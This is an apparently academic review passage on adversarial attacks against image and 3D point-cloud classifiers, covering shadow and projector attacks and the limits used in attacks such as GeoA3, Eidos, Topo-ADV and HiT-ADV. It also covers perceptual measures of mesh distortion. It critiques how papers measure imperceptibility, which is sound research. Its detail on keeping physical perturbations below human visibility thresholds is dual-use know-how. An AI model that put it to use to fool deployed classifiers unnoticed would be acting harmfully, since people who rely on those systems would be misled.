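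Spherical harmonics describe light that is the same everywhere in the scene. They cannot describe a shadow with an edge or a projector beam, because these light neighbouring points on a surface differently. Attacks that use shadows or projectors need other limits.

A shadow attack can control the shadow's outline and position, but the scene largely determines how dark the shadow is. If the sun supplies four-fifths of the light on a wall, a shadow there is a fifth as bright as the sunlit wall. A pixel value proportional to brightness would drop from 200 to 40, far more than the usual limits on pixel changes allow, yet such shadows are common on sunny days. Limiting the shadow's darkness would do little to make the attack less noticeable, and a shadow too faint for the sunlight might look odder than a dark one.

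Human vision may help such an attacker. Rensink and Cavanagh (2004) argue that a shadow is not part of the structure of the world, so the visual system has little need to represent it for its own sake. Mistaking the edge of a shadow for the edge of an object would also cause serious errors. In tests, people take longer to notice when a shadow vanishes from a picture than when an object does. But Lopez-Moreno and colleagues describe earlier work in which shadows do help people judge where light comes from. So a passer-by may ignore a strange shadow on a sign, but the shadow could help an inspector work out what cast it.

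A projector can light each spot on a surface separately, so the attacker can again do something close to editing pixels. But it can only add light, not darken a surface, and its effect fades in a bright room. *Projecting Trouble* (2018) describes an attack on a toy car in front of a web camera. The classifier at first gave the car 89% for "automobile" and 11% for "truck". The projector cast a grid of 32 by 32 squares, and a search program chose the colour and position of one square while the rest stayed white.

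The experiment limits the attack's area to one square in 1,024, much like an L-0 limit on a picture. This limit doesn't count the white light projected over the car, which an observer would see before the coloured square. The controls were the room's own light, plain white light from the projector, and a square in a random place. The random square and the optimised one were only slightly stronger attacks than plain white light. Most of the effect therefore came from adding light, and a study without the white-light control could have credited it to the pattern. The classifier's answers were stable only after the experimenters controlled the room's lighting, so changes in light can cause some errors without an attacker.

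Some lighting attacks change the picture instead of the scene. *Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) reviews attacks that project light onto faces, relight a picture with a physical model, or transform its brightness directly, and proposes a method that computes the change without a neural network. Uneven brightening of pixels need not follow the shapes in the picture. For example, it can lighten a wall and the underside of a shelf equally, which a lamp above them would not do. An L-p norm can measure this change, but a limit in degrees or lamp strengths does not apply to it.

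Hull and colleagues attribute the small number of lighting attacks to a shortage of tools that can realistically control the light across a whole scene. Relighting papers such as *Light as Deception* argue that viewers will overlook a change in lighting if they have no clean version to compare it with. The experiments on light direction partly support this argument, since people without an original missed large inconsistencies. They do not support it for a laser spot or a patch of coloured light, which differs from its surroundings in strength and colour, because Ostrovsky's viewers quickly found differences in those properties.

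A lamp also has to be switched on, but none of the participants in these studies watched the light change on an object in front of them. Ostrovsky's and Lopez-Moreno's participants saw still pictures, and Pearce's saw a moment of darkness between one light and the next, which hides the change itself. A projector that switches on while a guard is watching would probably be much easier to notice than these thresholds suggest, and a lamp that brightens gradually over an hour might be harder.

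## Setting limits and comparing attacks

Attackers can use the experiments on light to estimate roughly how large a change people will miss. They rarely have such an estimate for shape. Many attacks on shape use a search to set how far the surface moves, and the only criterion is whether the classifier still errs.

### Searching for a penalty

GeoA3, the attack by Wen and colleagues, works this way. It minimises

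$$-\log p(P') + \beta\,\big(\text{Chamfer} + 0.1\times\text{Hausdorff} + 1\times\text{curvature}\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label the attacker wants, and $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between that label and the shape.

The three weights are hard to interpret alone because the terms differ so much in size. For the earlier spike, where one point in 1,024 sticks out by 0.2 from a sphere of radius 1, the weighted Hausdorff, curvature and Chamfer terms are about 0.004, 0.0005 and 0.00005. The Hausdorff term has the smallest weight but makes up almost nine-tenths of the penalty. For the swelling of 0.01, the weighted Chamfer term is about twenty times as large as the weighted Hausdorff term.

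The search starts with $\beta$ at 2,500, so the spike adds about 11 to the objective. Raising the wrong label's probability from 10% to 90% lowers the first term by only 2.2, so a spike that achieved this would still increase the objective. At a $\beta$ of 250, the spike adds only 1.1, so the objective would fall and the attack would include the spike.

The program runs 500 steps with the starting value of $\beta$. If the attack succeeds, the program raises $\beta$ to force a smaller change. If the attack fails, it lowers $\beta$ to allow a larger one. This binary search runs for ten rounds, or 5,000 steps, for each combination of object and target label, and each combination ends with its own $\beta$. As with Xiao's penalty, the distance therefore differs from object to object, with no common limit.

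The first term also affects the distance. Because $-\log p$ never quite reaches zero, the attack keeps distorting the shape after the wrong label has the highest score. Many attacks instead use a margin loss, which stops driving the distortion at that point. When Wen and colleagues switched to a margin loss, their score for irregular surfaces fell from 0.097 to 0.082. Part of GeoA3's distortion therefore comes from making the classifier more confident in the wrong label, which also helps the attack survive outlier removal.

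### What the ablation measures

Wen and colleagues removed each of the three geometric terms in turn, a procedure known as an ablation. Every version fooled PointNet every time, so the comparison is at equal success. They scored the results with

$$R(P') = \max_{p\in P'}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{N}_p} d(q, T_p)$$

where $T_p$ is a plane fitted to the $k=16$ nearest neighbours of point $p$, and $d(q,T_p)$ is the distance from neighbour $q$ to that plane. The score of a cloud is the value at its most irregular point.

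GeoA3 scored 0.0968 with its Chamfer, curvature and Hausdorff terms all included. The score rose to 0.1020 without the Chamfer term, 0.1055 without the curvature term and 0.1588 without the Hausdorff term. That last score is barely better than those of three earlier attacks, which ranged from 0.160 to 0.177. This fits the calculation for the spike, where the Hausdorff term contributed the most.

The score is above zero even for an untouched object. A point on the edge of an unaltered cube scores about 0.04 to 0.06 with 1,024 points, and a corner can score more. The main results give no score for the unaltered clouds, which include beds, tables and bookshelves, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.097 came from the attack.

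The score also stops rising for tall spikes. Once a spike is taller than about half the radius of its neighbourhood, the best-fitting plane is upright and passes through the spike's tip. On the sphere this happens at a height of about 0.125, so spikes of height 0.2 and 0.4 both score about 0.11.

GeoA3's score hardly changed with more points, from 0.0988 with 2,048 to 0.0997 with 4,096. Wen and colleagues had raised $k$ in proportion, to 32 and 64, so each neighbourhood still covered the same area of the surface. With $k$ fixed at 16, a neighbourhood in the 4,096-point cloud would be half as wide, and the cube's edge would score half as much.

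### From a limit to something visible

Simple arithmetic turns a limit into an angle at the viewer's eye. If the object has radius $r$, the limit is $\epsilon$ on the scale where the radius is 1, and the viewer stands at distance $s$, then

$$\text{angle} \approx \frac{\epsilon\, r}{s}$$

in radians. A limit of 0.002 on an object with a radius of 1 m is 2 mm. From 5 m away that is about 1.4 arcminutes, and from 20 m about 0.3. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the strokes of the letters on the 20/20 line of an eye chart are 1 arcminute wide. Other limits in the literature look very different on the same object:

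| Limit | Used by | Size on the object | Angle from 5 m | Angle from 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | Liu and colleagues | 2 mm | 1.4 arcminutes | 0.3 arcminutes |
| 0.05 | Liu, Yu and Su | 5 cm | 34 arcminutes | 9 arcminutes |
| 0.18 | Pang and colleagues | 18 cm | 124 arcminutes | 31 arcminutes |
| 0.55 | *Topo-ADV* | 55 cm | 378 arcminutes | 95 arcminutes |

A limit of 0.18 lets a point on the outline shift by about 30 arcminutes for a viewer 20 m away, which is the width of the full moon. Attacks often stay well within such limits, but the limits don't guarantee smaller shifts.

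A displacement covers its full visual angle only at the object's outline, where points can move sideways across the view. A point in the middle of the object that moves towards the viewer hardly changes its place in the picture. Based on position alone, a change of 2 mm should be very hard to see from 20 m.

Shading can reveal a 2 mm displacement that is too small to see directly from 20 m, because moving a surface unevenly also tilts it. Suppose an attacker adds a ripple that moves the surface by up to 2 mm, with crests 10 cm apart. The surface tilts by up to 7 degrees, and under a lamp at 45 degrees some slopes become 13% darker and others 12% brighter. From 20 m the crests are 17 arcminutes apart, about 50 times the angle of the displacement, so a viewer would probably see light and dark stripes.

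The result depends on the light. A matt ripple this shallow would almost disappear under perfectly even light, and a lamp close to the surface would make it much more obvious. Distance helps the attacker more when the ripple is fine. Seen from 20 m, crests 2 cm apart are separated by 3.4 arcminutes, but from 100 m they are too close together for the eye to separate. A limit on displacement therefore needs a second limit on tilt, or on how close together the crests may be, and both limits need to be specified for a viewing distance.

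### Comparing attacks in one table

*Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* compares four attacks after turning each altered shape into a mesh and sampling points from it again. One of them is the KNN attack, a 2020 method that keeps each point close to its neighbours. The results against PointNet++, a successor of PointNet that looks at points in local groups, were:

| Attack | Success rate | Chamfer distance | Change in Gaussian curvature |
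|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 6.24% | 0.0027 | 0.0122 |
| GeoA3 | 11.20% | 0.0192 | 0.0031 |
| Mesh Attack | 94.79% | 0.0045 | 0.0046 |
| Miao and colleagues | 99.58% | 0.0040 | 0.0004 |

The KNN attack has the lowest Chamfer distance, yet Miao and colleagues say its surfaces have dense, irregular deformations. If they are right, the Chamfer distance ranks a rough surface ahead of a smoother one, as the ripples in the earlier examples would lead us to expect. The Chamfer distance is then also weak support for their own attack where that attack has the lower distance, as it narrowly does against PointNet (0.0031, compared with 0.0034 for KNN).

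Their lead in the last column is much larger, but that score is the loss that their attack minimises, and none of the other three attacks is designed to reduce it. A value eleven times lower than Mesh Attack's shows that the optimisation worked, not that the surface looks more natural. The comparison in Wen and colleagues' paper has a milder form of this problem, since the irregularity score responds to the same spikes that GeoA3's terms penalise.

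The success rates make the distances even harder to compare. The test set has 2,468 objects, so if the KNN attack tried each object once, it succeeded on at most 154 of them. Miao and colleagues do not specify whether they averaged the distances over successful attacks or over all attempts, and they report no error bars. An average over successes covers only the objects that were easiest to attack. If they averaged over all attempts, about 94% of the attacks included had failed.

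The KNN and GeoA3 rows may also combine different experiments. Their six success rates, for each attack on three classifiers, match those in Wen and colleagues' paper to the hundredth of a percent. Wen and colleagues got the GeoA3 rates with a version designed to deform the surface, run on clouds of 10,000 points. For both attacks, they reconstructed the altered surface and resampled it before testing the classifier. Their table has no Chamfer distances, so Miao and colleagues presumably took the success rates from it and computed the distances themselves, perhaps on other altered objects.

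The distances in the table are for the purely digital attack. To make the altered shapes work after rotation, Miao and colleagues search for the rotations that weaken the attack most and optimise the shapes against those. Against PointNet, this raised the Chamfer distance from 0.0031 to 0.0074 and lowered the success rate from 98.45% to 82.50%. The objects they 3D-printed came from the rotation experiment, so 0.0074 is the better guide to how much a printed object differs from the original.

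### How the measures trade off

A fairer way to compare measures is to run the same attack several times, minimising a different measure each time. *Eidos* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind Mesh Attack) does this with a two-phase attack that needs no search for $\beta$. The attack first moves the points in the direction that most quickly makes the classifier err. Once the label is wrong, it reduces the chosen measure, moving only at right angles to that direction so that the classifier's output stays nearly constant. If the correct label returns, the first phase resumes.

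They attacked 1,000 clouds of 1,024 points, and every version fooled PointNet every time. The Chamfer and Hausdorff distances here are one-way and squared:

| Measure minimised | L-2 size | Chamfer | Hausdorff | Curvature consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-2 size | 0.071 | 0.000061 | 0.0141 | 0.0012 |
| Chamfer | 0.507 | 0.000037 | 0.0093 | 0.0016 |
| Hausdorff | 0.576 | 0.000158 | 0.0026 | 0.0035 |
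| Curvature consistency | 0.726 | 0.000347 | 0.0507 | 0.0020 |

Minimising the Hausdorff distance gave the lowest Hausdorff distance but the worst curvature consistency. Minimising the curvature term gave the worst values on the other three measures, with a Hausdorff distance almost 20 times as large as the best one. It also did not give the best curvature score, probably because the term is hard to optimise with fixed steps. With shrinking steps, the curvature score improved to 0.0016.

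The attack can also reduce several measures in turn, after making their directions perpendicular to one another so that improving one interferes less with the others. Minimising all four gave an L-2 size of 0.337, a Chamfer distance of 0.000088, a Hausdorff distance of 0.0071 and a curvature score of 0.0011. These results were better than most of those from minimising a single measure, but no combination was best on every measure. Zhang and colleagues found that adding the L-2 size generally helped, while the Hausdorff and curvature terms together did poorly without it.

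The ranking of attacks therefore depends on the measure. Against DGCNN, Eidos with all four measures had a lower Chamfer distance than GeoA3 (0.00045 against 0.00070) but a worse curvature score (0.0053 against 0.0023). A paper that reported only one of these measures could make either attack look less noticeable than the other.

The same comparison gives GeoA3 an L-2 size of 19.5 against DGCNN, which is hard to believe. A typical point would have moved by 0.61, more than half the object's radius. A Chamfer distance of 0.0007 is unlikely to go with such large movements unless the points swapped places. The program may have lost track of which altered point belonged to which original. Checking one measure against another can reveal errors that a single measure would hide.

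### Limiting several measures at once

The attack *Topo-ADV* (April 2026) gives equal weight to four geometric penalties: the Chamfer distance, the change in normals, the change in curvature, and a Laplacian loss on the displacements. It also has the limit of 0.55 on each point, and a term that alters the shape's topology, meaning its connected pieces, loops and cavities. The objective uses fixed weights of 10 for fooling the classifier, 5 for the geometric terms and 0.001 for topology, with no search for a penalty weight. The attack stops once the wrong label is stable.

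The penalties do not keep every measure small. On ShapeNet Part, a collection of 3D models, *Topo-ADV* had the best score of eleven attacks against DGCNN for even spacing of the points, at 0.015 against 0.187 for the next best. It was the worst of the eleven on a score that compares how much curvature varies in the two clouds, at 3.87 against 0.66 for HiT-ADV. The paper describes these scores as a good balance between stealth and strength, but they could equally mean that the attack keeps the points evenly spaced and in doing so changes how the surface bends.

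*Topo-ADV*'s lead in spacing is also suspiciously large. On ModelNet40, another collection of models, it scored 0.012, while the ten rival attacks on PointNet scored between 0.288 and 0.381. Some rivals move points very little, so their scores should be close to that of the unaltered clouds. A score 24 times lower would then mean that *Topo-ADV* made the spacing far more even than it was originally. A difference in scale or in the program that computes the score seems more likely.

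The attack's average distances suggest that a few points move a long way. On ModelNet40 it had a Chamfer distance of 0.0024, a Hausdorff distance of 0.23 and an L-2 size of 0.54. If none of these is a squared distance, they are consistent with a cloud in which about five points move by 0.23 each and the rest barely move. On the mug with a radius of 5 cm, a movement of 0.23 is more than a centimetre. These averages may not describe any single object, but the low Chamfer distance is no evidence against visible outliers.

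*Topo-ADV* also tests its attack without some of its terms. With only the term that fools the classifier, the attack succeeded 99.19% of the time, compared with 99.86% for the full version. The ablation reports success rates but no distances, so it does not show how much the four geometric penalties reduce the perturbation. Early stopping may explain part of the small average change.

### What a report has to state

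The name of a measure and a number are not enough to compare attacks. For GeoA3 against PointNet, *Eidos* reports a Chamfer distance of 0.00048 and a success rate of 97%, while Miao and colleagues report a distance of 0.0066, almost 14 times as much, and a success rate of 19.65%. In *Eidos*, any wrong label counted as a success, and the distance was measured directly on the attacked points. Miao and colleagues required a particular label and measured the distance after reconstructing the surface. Both distances may be correct, but neither applies to GeoA3 in general.

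A report should state the scale (the radius to which the objects were fitted, and preferably their real size), the number of points and the sampling method. It should give the formula, including whether it squares distances, measures them in one direction or both, and adds or averages them. For measures that depend on neighbours, it should also state the number of neighbours.

A report should give the worst case along with the mean. When Zhang and colleagues minimised the L-2 size, its average was 0.071. The Hausdorff distance, which is a squared distance here, cannot exceed the square of an object's L-2 size, so an object with the average L-2 size has a Hausdorff distance of at most 0.005. The average Hausdorff distance was 0.0141. Their curves show that a few objects had an L-2 size of around 2, and four such objects among the 1,000 could account for the whole average Hausdorff distance.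 Most of the altered clouds were thus much closer to the originals than the average, and a few were much further away. A report could give the median, the 95th percentile and the maximum, with a picture of the object that has the maximum.

Distances are comparable only at equal success rates. Suppose that 96 of 100 objects need a change of 0.0002 and the other four need 0.005. An attack that succeeds on all 100 has an average change of about 0.0004. One that fails on the four hard objects has an average of 0.0002 over its successes and looks twice as subtle, although both attacks make the same changes to the other 96.

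Zhang and colleagues avoid this by drawing a curve for each attack. For every distance $D$ it gives

$$S(D) = \frac{\text{objects fooled with a change smaller than } D}{\text{all objects attacked}}$$

The printed formula divides by the number of successes, but the curves are described as ending at the success rate, which requires dividing by the total number of objects. The curve can also be used to evaluate an attack at a common limit when the attack itself had none. If GeoA3 gives each object its own distance, $S(0.0005)$ is the share of objects that it fools while staying within 0.0005. An attack designed for that limit might fool more, so this share is a lower bound on what is possible.

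To compare two attacks, a reader picks a success rate both reach and looks up the distance each needs. Against the Point-Transformer classifier, GeoA3 reached only 61.4% and Eidos reached 100%, so the two can be compared up to 61.4%. In Miao's table, the KNN attack on PointNet++ can be compared with another attack only up to a 6.24% success rate, and even there the two attacks may have fooled different objects.

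## Testing the measures against what people see

Computer-graphics researchers wanted to change surfaces without people noticing well before anyone attacked 3D models. Compressing a model, removing some of its triangles or hiding a digital watermark in it moves the surface, and researchers need to know how much movement people will miss. So they have shown distorted models to viewers, collected ratings and checked which measures matched the ratings. *Perceptual Metrics for Static and Dynamic Triangle Meshes* (Corsini, Larabi and colleagues, 2013) reviews this work.

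### Ratings of distorted shapes

In a typical test, researchers distort a few models in several ways and at several strengths, then ask people to rate each version. The average rating of a version is its mean opinion score. The researchers rank the versions by this score and again by a measure such as the Hausdorff distance, and compare the two rankings with the Spearman correlation

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

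where $n$ is the number of versions and $d_i$ the difference between version $i$'s places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. Only the order matters, so taking the square root of every distance changes nothing.

Corsini and colleagues compiled results for four public databases. The general-purpose database contains models with noise or smoothing applied to the whole object or only to its smooth, rough or intermediate areas. People scored these models from 0 (identical to the original) to 10. The masking database contains models with noise on either smooth or rough areas. The simplification database contains models reduced to 20% or 50% of their triangles. For the compression database, people saw an original with two distorted versions and chose which of the two they preferred.

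| | General-purpose | Masking | Simplification | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 88 | 26 | 30 | 68 |
| Observers | 12 | 11 | 65 | 69 |
| Hausdorff distance | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| RMS error | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| MSDM2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| FMPD | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| DAME | 0.77 | 0.68 | – | 0.86 |

The RMS (root-mean-square) error is the square root of the average squared distance between the surfaces, so it is closely related to the Chamfer distance. The last three rows are perceptual measures, designed to match viewers' judgments. MSDM2 and FMPD compare how the surfaces bend. DAME compares the angles between adjacent triangles, so it needs two meshes with the same connections and cannot handle simplified models.

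The Hausdorff distance did so badly on the first two databases that chance could explain the result. Two unrelated rankings of 26 models typically have a correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative, and two unrelated rankings of 88 models about 0.1. RMS error did better, but still far worse than the perceptual measures. Corsini and colleagues illustrate why with two watermarked copies of a head of Venus. One has an RMS error of 0.0017 and scores 0.13 on MSDM, the forerunner of MSDM2. The other has only about half the RMS error, 0.0009, but it scores 0.54 on MSDM and looks worse.

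The perceptual measures probably do perform better than the others, but how much better is uncertain. Three of the review's six writers designed measures that it compares: Lavoué designed MSDM2, Wang designed FMPD, and Váša designed DAME. MSDM2 did best on a database that Lavoué built, and DAME did best on one that Váša helped to build. FMPD's results are better evidence, because it reached at least 0.80 on all four databases, including some from other groups. Two of the databases also use ratings from about a dozen people each, which adds to the uncertainty.

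Simple distances did best on simplification, where all the distortions are of one kind. Corsini and colleagues note that these distances can follow human judgement when a test varies a single uniform distortion, such as noise. A Chamfer distance may therefore be good enough to compare a weaker and a stronger setting of the same attack. It is a poor basis for claiming that bending a shape is less visible than leaving spikes on it, but attack papers mostly use it to compare different kinds of distortion like these.

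For some mixtures of distortions, the relation between measured error and perceived distortion can even reverse. In a study of animated meshes, 170 people rated how distorted different versions looked, some with random noise and others with smooth, wave-like shifts of the vertices. On four of the animations, the linear correlation between RMS error and perceived distortion ranged from −0.28 to −0.69, so versions with larger errors tended to look better. STED, a measure designed for animation, had a correlation of at least 0.92 on all four. *Perceptual quality assessment of 3D dynamic meshes* describes a larger public collection, with human ratings of 276 distorted animations.

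### How a perceptual measure works

MSDM2 adapts an idea from the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure of how alike two pictures are. SSIM compares the brightness of small patches of the pictures, and MSDM2 compares the curvature of small patches of the surfaces. It works in these steps:

1. Compute how sharply the surface bends at each vertex of both meshes.
2. Draw a small window around each vertex, and find the matching window on the other mesh.
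3. Compute the mean and variance of the curvature in each window, and the covariance between the two windows.
4. Turn the differences between these statistics into a local distance $D_i$ for window $i$.
5. Combine the local distances into one score.

Each statistic responds to a different kind of damage. The mean changes when a flat area becomes bent, and the variance changes when a smooth area becomes bumpy. The covariance falls when the bumps are as large as before but in different places. MSDM2 repeats the comparison at several window sizes and, unlike its predecessor, can compare two meshes that have different triangles.

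Comparing relative variation also builds in some knowledge of human vision. If $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the standard deviations in two matching windows, SSIM's term for variation is, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

$$\frac{2\sigma\sigma'}{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2}$$

Suppose we apply this term to curvature, and an attack raises the standard deviation by 0.5 everywhere. In a rough area the standard deviation goes from 1 to 1.5, and the term falls from 1 to 0.92. In a smooth area it goes from 0.1 to 0.6, and the term falls from 1 to 0.32. The same added roughness counts as a much bigger change on the smooth area, where people also notice it more.

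For the final step, MSDM2 uses a Minkowski sum, which in its averaged form is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary average, which, like the Chamfer distance, hides small defects. If one window in 1,000 has a distance of 1 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.001. With $p=3$ the score is 0.1, so a single spike has a fair chance of affecting the result. PCQM, a measure for coloured point clouds, similarly compares curvature around matching points and adds terms for colour. Most clouds in attack papers have no colour, so only the curvature part would apply to them.

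FMPD (Fast Mesh Perceptual Distance) measures the local roughness at each vertex as the Laplacian of the Gaussian curvature, which is how much the curvature there differs from the curvature nearby. It then adjusts the roughness so that a smooth area becoming rough counts for a lot, while a rough area staying rough counts for little. It averages the adjusted roughness over each mesh's surface and takes the difference between the two averages as the distance between the meshes.

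This makes FMPD fast and avoids having to match the vertices of the two meshes. But an attacker who roughens one part of an object and smooths another can leave the average unchanged. Gaussian curvature causes a further problem because it is zero on the rippled sheet discussed earlier, just as on a flat one. On a mesh whose edges run along the crests, FMPD therefore gives even the fine ripple a distance of zero. A measure can closely match people's judgments of noise, smoothing and compression and still completely miss a visible change of another kind.

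### How far a vertex can move before people see it

A mean opinion score measures how bad a model looks, but judging whether people would notice a change requires a visibility threshold. In *Just noticeable distortion profile for flat-shaded 3D mesh surfaces*, Nader, Wang and colleagues (2016) ran experiments to find how far a vertex must move before a person notices. They extended the work to smoothly shaded meshes in *Visual Contrast Sensitivity and Discrimination for 3D Meshes and their Applications*.

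The method starts from two facts about vision. The first is that people detect faint contrast best in patterns that are neither too fine nor too coarse, where fineness is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. In models of vision used for images, sensitivity usually peaks at 4 to 6 cycles per degree, and the upper limit of vision is about 30. Nader and colleagues found the peak at about 3.5 cycles per degree on meshes. The second fact is masking, which means that once a surface has visible contrast of its own, the smallest change people can detect grows roughly in proportion to that contrast.

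For each vertex, the program computes the contrast of the surrounding triangles from their normals and the light, and the fineness of the pattern from the triangles' apparent size. It uses these to predict the smallest visible change in contrast, then calculates how far the vertex can move before the change becomes visible. This gives each vertex its own limit instead of a single $\epsilon$ for the whole surface.

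We can apply the sensitivity curve to the earlier ripples. From 20 m, the ripple with crests 10 cm apart has 3.5 cycles per degree, which is about where the eye is most sensitive. Crests 2 cm apart have 17 cycles per degree from 20 m and 87 from 100 m, which is too fine for anyone to see. On the mug held 40 cm away, the fine ripple has 7 cycles per degree and the long one only 0.14. Corsini and colleagues show two deformed heads of Venus with equal RMS errors, one with a pattern of about 0.1 cycles per degree and the other with about 4. Only the second looks badly damaged.

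The maps are also relevant to the disagreement over which way an attacker should move points. Nader and colleagues found that, on a flat surface, people notice even small displacements along the normal but tolerate displacements within the surface. This supports Tang and colleagues' argument for keeping points on the surface, at least when a viewer sees a shaded surface instead of dots. In the maps, the tolerated displacement is also larger on a coarse mesh than on a fine one, as expected from the relation between displacement and tilt. An attacker who refines a mesh to gain control over its shading therefore has to make smaller displacements for people to miss them.

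Thresholds for smooth shading, which blends the normals across each triangle, were generally 5 to 10 times as large as those for flat shading, which gives each triangle one brightness. A 3D printer that follows a coarse mesh makes real flat faces, so a change that is invisible in a smoothly shaded picture may be visible on the print.

Any such threshold also depends on lighting and viewing distance, which an observer may be able to change. Nader and colleagues added noise to a Venus model at the threshold for one light direction, and the noise became visible when the light moved. Noise set for a distant view became visible when the camera came closer. They therefore computed thresholds for many light directions, kept the lowest, and assumed the noise had the fineness that is easiest to see. In their pictures, noise at these stricter limits stayed hidden when the light or distance changed.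 The stricter limits are the better choice for an object that people can pick up.

To test the model, they added noise to three copies of the Venus, with almost the same RMS error in each. They distributed the noise according to the model's thresholds on the first copy, according to the roughness of the surface on the second, and evenly on the third. They describe the noise as very difficult to notice on the first copy and visible on the other two, especially on the forehead. An earlier model that Daly designed for pictures also produced invisible noise, on a bust of Max Planck, but allowed only about half the RMS error ($8\times10^{-5}$ against $1.5\times10^{-4}$). Thresholds taken from experiments on flat pictures may therefore be too strict for shapes. In these tests, however, neighbouring vertices moved independently. An attack can move many vertices together in a pattern, which may be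 visible even if each displacement would be invisible on its own.

### Do complex regions hide an attack?

HiT-ADV relies on masking. In *Hide in Thicket*, which introduces the attack, Lou, Jia and colleagues argue that people can tell when a smooth area is no longer smooth but have no firm idea of the exact shape of a complicated one. They call this an "intuition", and design the attack to change shapes where curvature varies sharply.

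For each point, the program computes a hiding score, which is the standard deviation of Wen's curvature measure $\kappa$ among the point's nearest neighbours. It adds a score for how much the point matters to the classifier, and picks centres with high totals, spread over the object. Each centre $i$ gets a displacement $\delta_i$, and the other points move with the centres according to

$$p'_j - p_j = \frac{\sum_i \delta_i\, G_i(p_j)}{\sum_i G_i(p_j)}, \qquad G_i(p) = e^{-\|\tilde p_i-p\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}$$

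where $\tilde p_i$ is the position of centre $i$, and $\sigma_i$ sets how far its influence reaches. Penalties keep the displacements small and the reach wide, with a narrower reach for centres in complex areas.

The masking database supports part of the idea, since its 11 observers found noise far less visible on rough areas than on smooth ones. But masking is strongest when the hidden pattern and the one hiding it are similar in fineness, direction and position. HiT-ADV makes broad bumps, so the finer detail around them may hide them poorly. Broad bumps are still hard to see because people are less sensitive to coarse patterns. The attack's changes may therefore go unnoticed more because they are smooth than because of where they are placed.

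The hiding score also does not measure the kind of roughness studied in the masking experiments. On a cube, it is zero in the middle of each face and positive near the edges and corners, but a cube's edges are regular, and most people would notice a bend in one. On a chair or an aeroplane, high scores are likely at legs, wingtips and joints, which often form the object's outline. Corsini and colleagues describe a study of simplified human figures in which viewers identified errors in the outline most easily, while errors in lighting and texture had a minor effect. The score misses fine texture that could mask a change, such as the weave of a cushion, because the points are too far apart to record it.

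Adding the two scores weakens the restriction further. Both run from 0 to 1 and have equal weight by default. A point on a smooth panel that scores 1 for its effect on the classifier and 0.1 for hiding therefore ranks above a point in a complex area that scores 0.3 for effect and 0.7 for hiding.

The displacement formula can also move smooth areas. Its weights always add up to 1, so even a point far from every centre moves by a mixture of the centres' displacements, mostly that of the centre with the largest weight. Suppose two centres with $\sigma=0.2$ are at opposite edges of a panel, 1 unit apart, and one moves out by 0.05 while the other moves in by 0.05. The surface then tilts most steeply halfway between them, by about 32 degrees, in the smoothest part of the panel. With $\sigma=0.5$ the tilt there is about 6 degrees. If the program applies the formula to the whole cloud, as printed,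 the deformation spreads beyond the complex regions.

Lou and colleagues compared HiT-ADV with nine other attacks, after adjusting all of them to succeed more than 96% of the time. On ModelNet40 against PointNet, HiT-ADV scored 0.47 on the change in the variation of curvature, and the next best attack scored 0.95 (lower is better). That measure uses the same standard deviation as the hiding score, and HiT-ADV has a penalty designed around it. HiT-ADV led only narrowly on even spacing (0.288 against 0.292 for GeoA3), and came fourth of the ten on the distance between neighbouring points. Neither the scores nor the pictures of altered clouds test the claim about human eyes. A direct test would put the same bump on a smooth area and on a complex area, and ask people which objects had changed.

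### Rendering the object and comparing pictures

A researcher can instead render the original and altered objects from many directions and compare the pictures with an image measure. This includes the effects of outline, light and material, which most surface measures leave out, and it works on any shape that a program can draw.

Nader and colleagues tested HDR-VDP-2, a program that predicts which differences between two pictures people will see. They rendered 3D models from 64 viewpoints on a sphere around each object, compared each pair of pictures and combined the scores with a Minkowski sum. On a model of a lion, the program predicted highly visible damage in the rough parts, even though the noise was at 85% of their own visibility threshold and they could not see it. They explain that moving a vertex on a curved surface shifts some details by a few pixels without changing the overall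 shape, and a program that compares pictures pixel by pixel counts each shift as a large difference. Because the lion example also favors their own model of visibility, an independent test would be more convincing.

Still pictures may also be a poor substitute for the object. Corsini and colleagues describe experiments by Rogowitz and Rushmeier in which people judged simplified models differently in motion than in still frames of the same motion. The size and setting of the display matter too. In a doctoral thesis, ALFarasani (2024) found that viewers judging meshes in virtual reality appeared more sensitive to some distortions. However, in studies of simplified models, image measures agreed with viewers better than plain geometric distances did. Nobody had tested image measures on the four public databases when Corsini and colleagues wrote, so the table above has no row for them.

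An image measure must also be right about pictures. Sen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, return to the experiment with the macaw, where people adjusted changes until they were just noticeable. If a distance $d$ matched human vision, every just-noticeable change would lie at the same distance from the original picture $x_0$. They therefore computed

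$$\kappa(d) = \frac{\max_v d(x_0+a_v v,\,x_0)}{\min_v d(x_0+a_v v,\,x_0)}$$

where $v$ is a type of change and $a_v$ the strength at which people noticed it. (This $\kappa$ has nothing to do with curvature.) A perfect measure would score 1. With ten types of change to three pictures, using the median of people who did notice, the scores were:

| Distance | Ratio of largest to smallest just-noticeable distance |
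|---|---|
| L-infinity | 14 |
| L-2 | 90 to 143 |
| Features of a neural network (L-2) | 381 to 683 |
| 1 − SSIM | 11,786 to 56,933 |

The very large ratios come partly from extreme cases. Two of the ten changes altered a single number out of 268,203, and about half of the participants gave up on them without seeing any change. Distance in the network's features also matches perception poorly for a less extreme pair of changes. On the macaw image, people noticed scattered red dots at a median feature distance of 1.8, but noticed a standard adversarial attack only at 13.6. The attack targeted Inception V3, the network that supplied the features. Fooling a network changes its internal description of the picture, so a distance based on that description can be large when the visible change is small.

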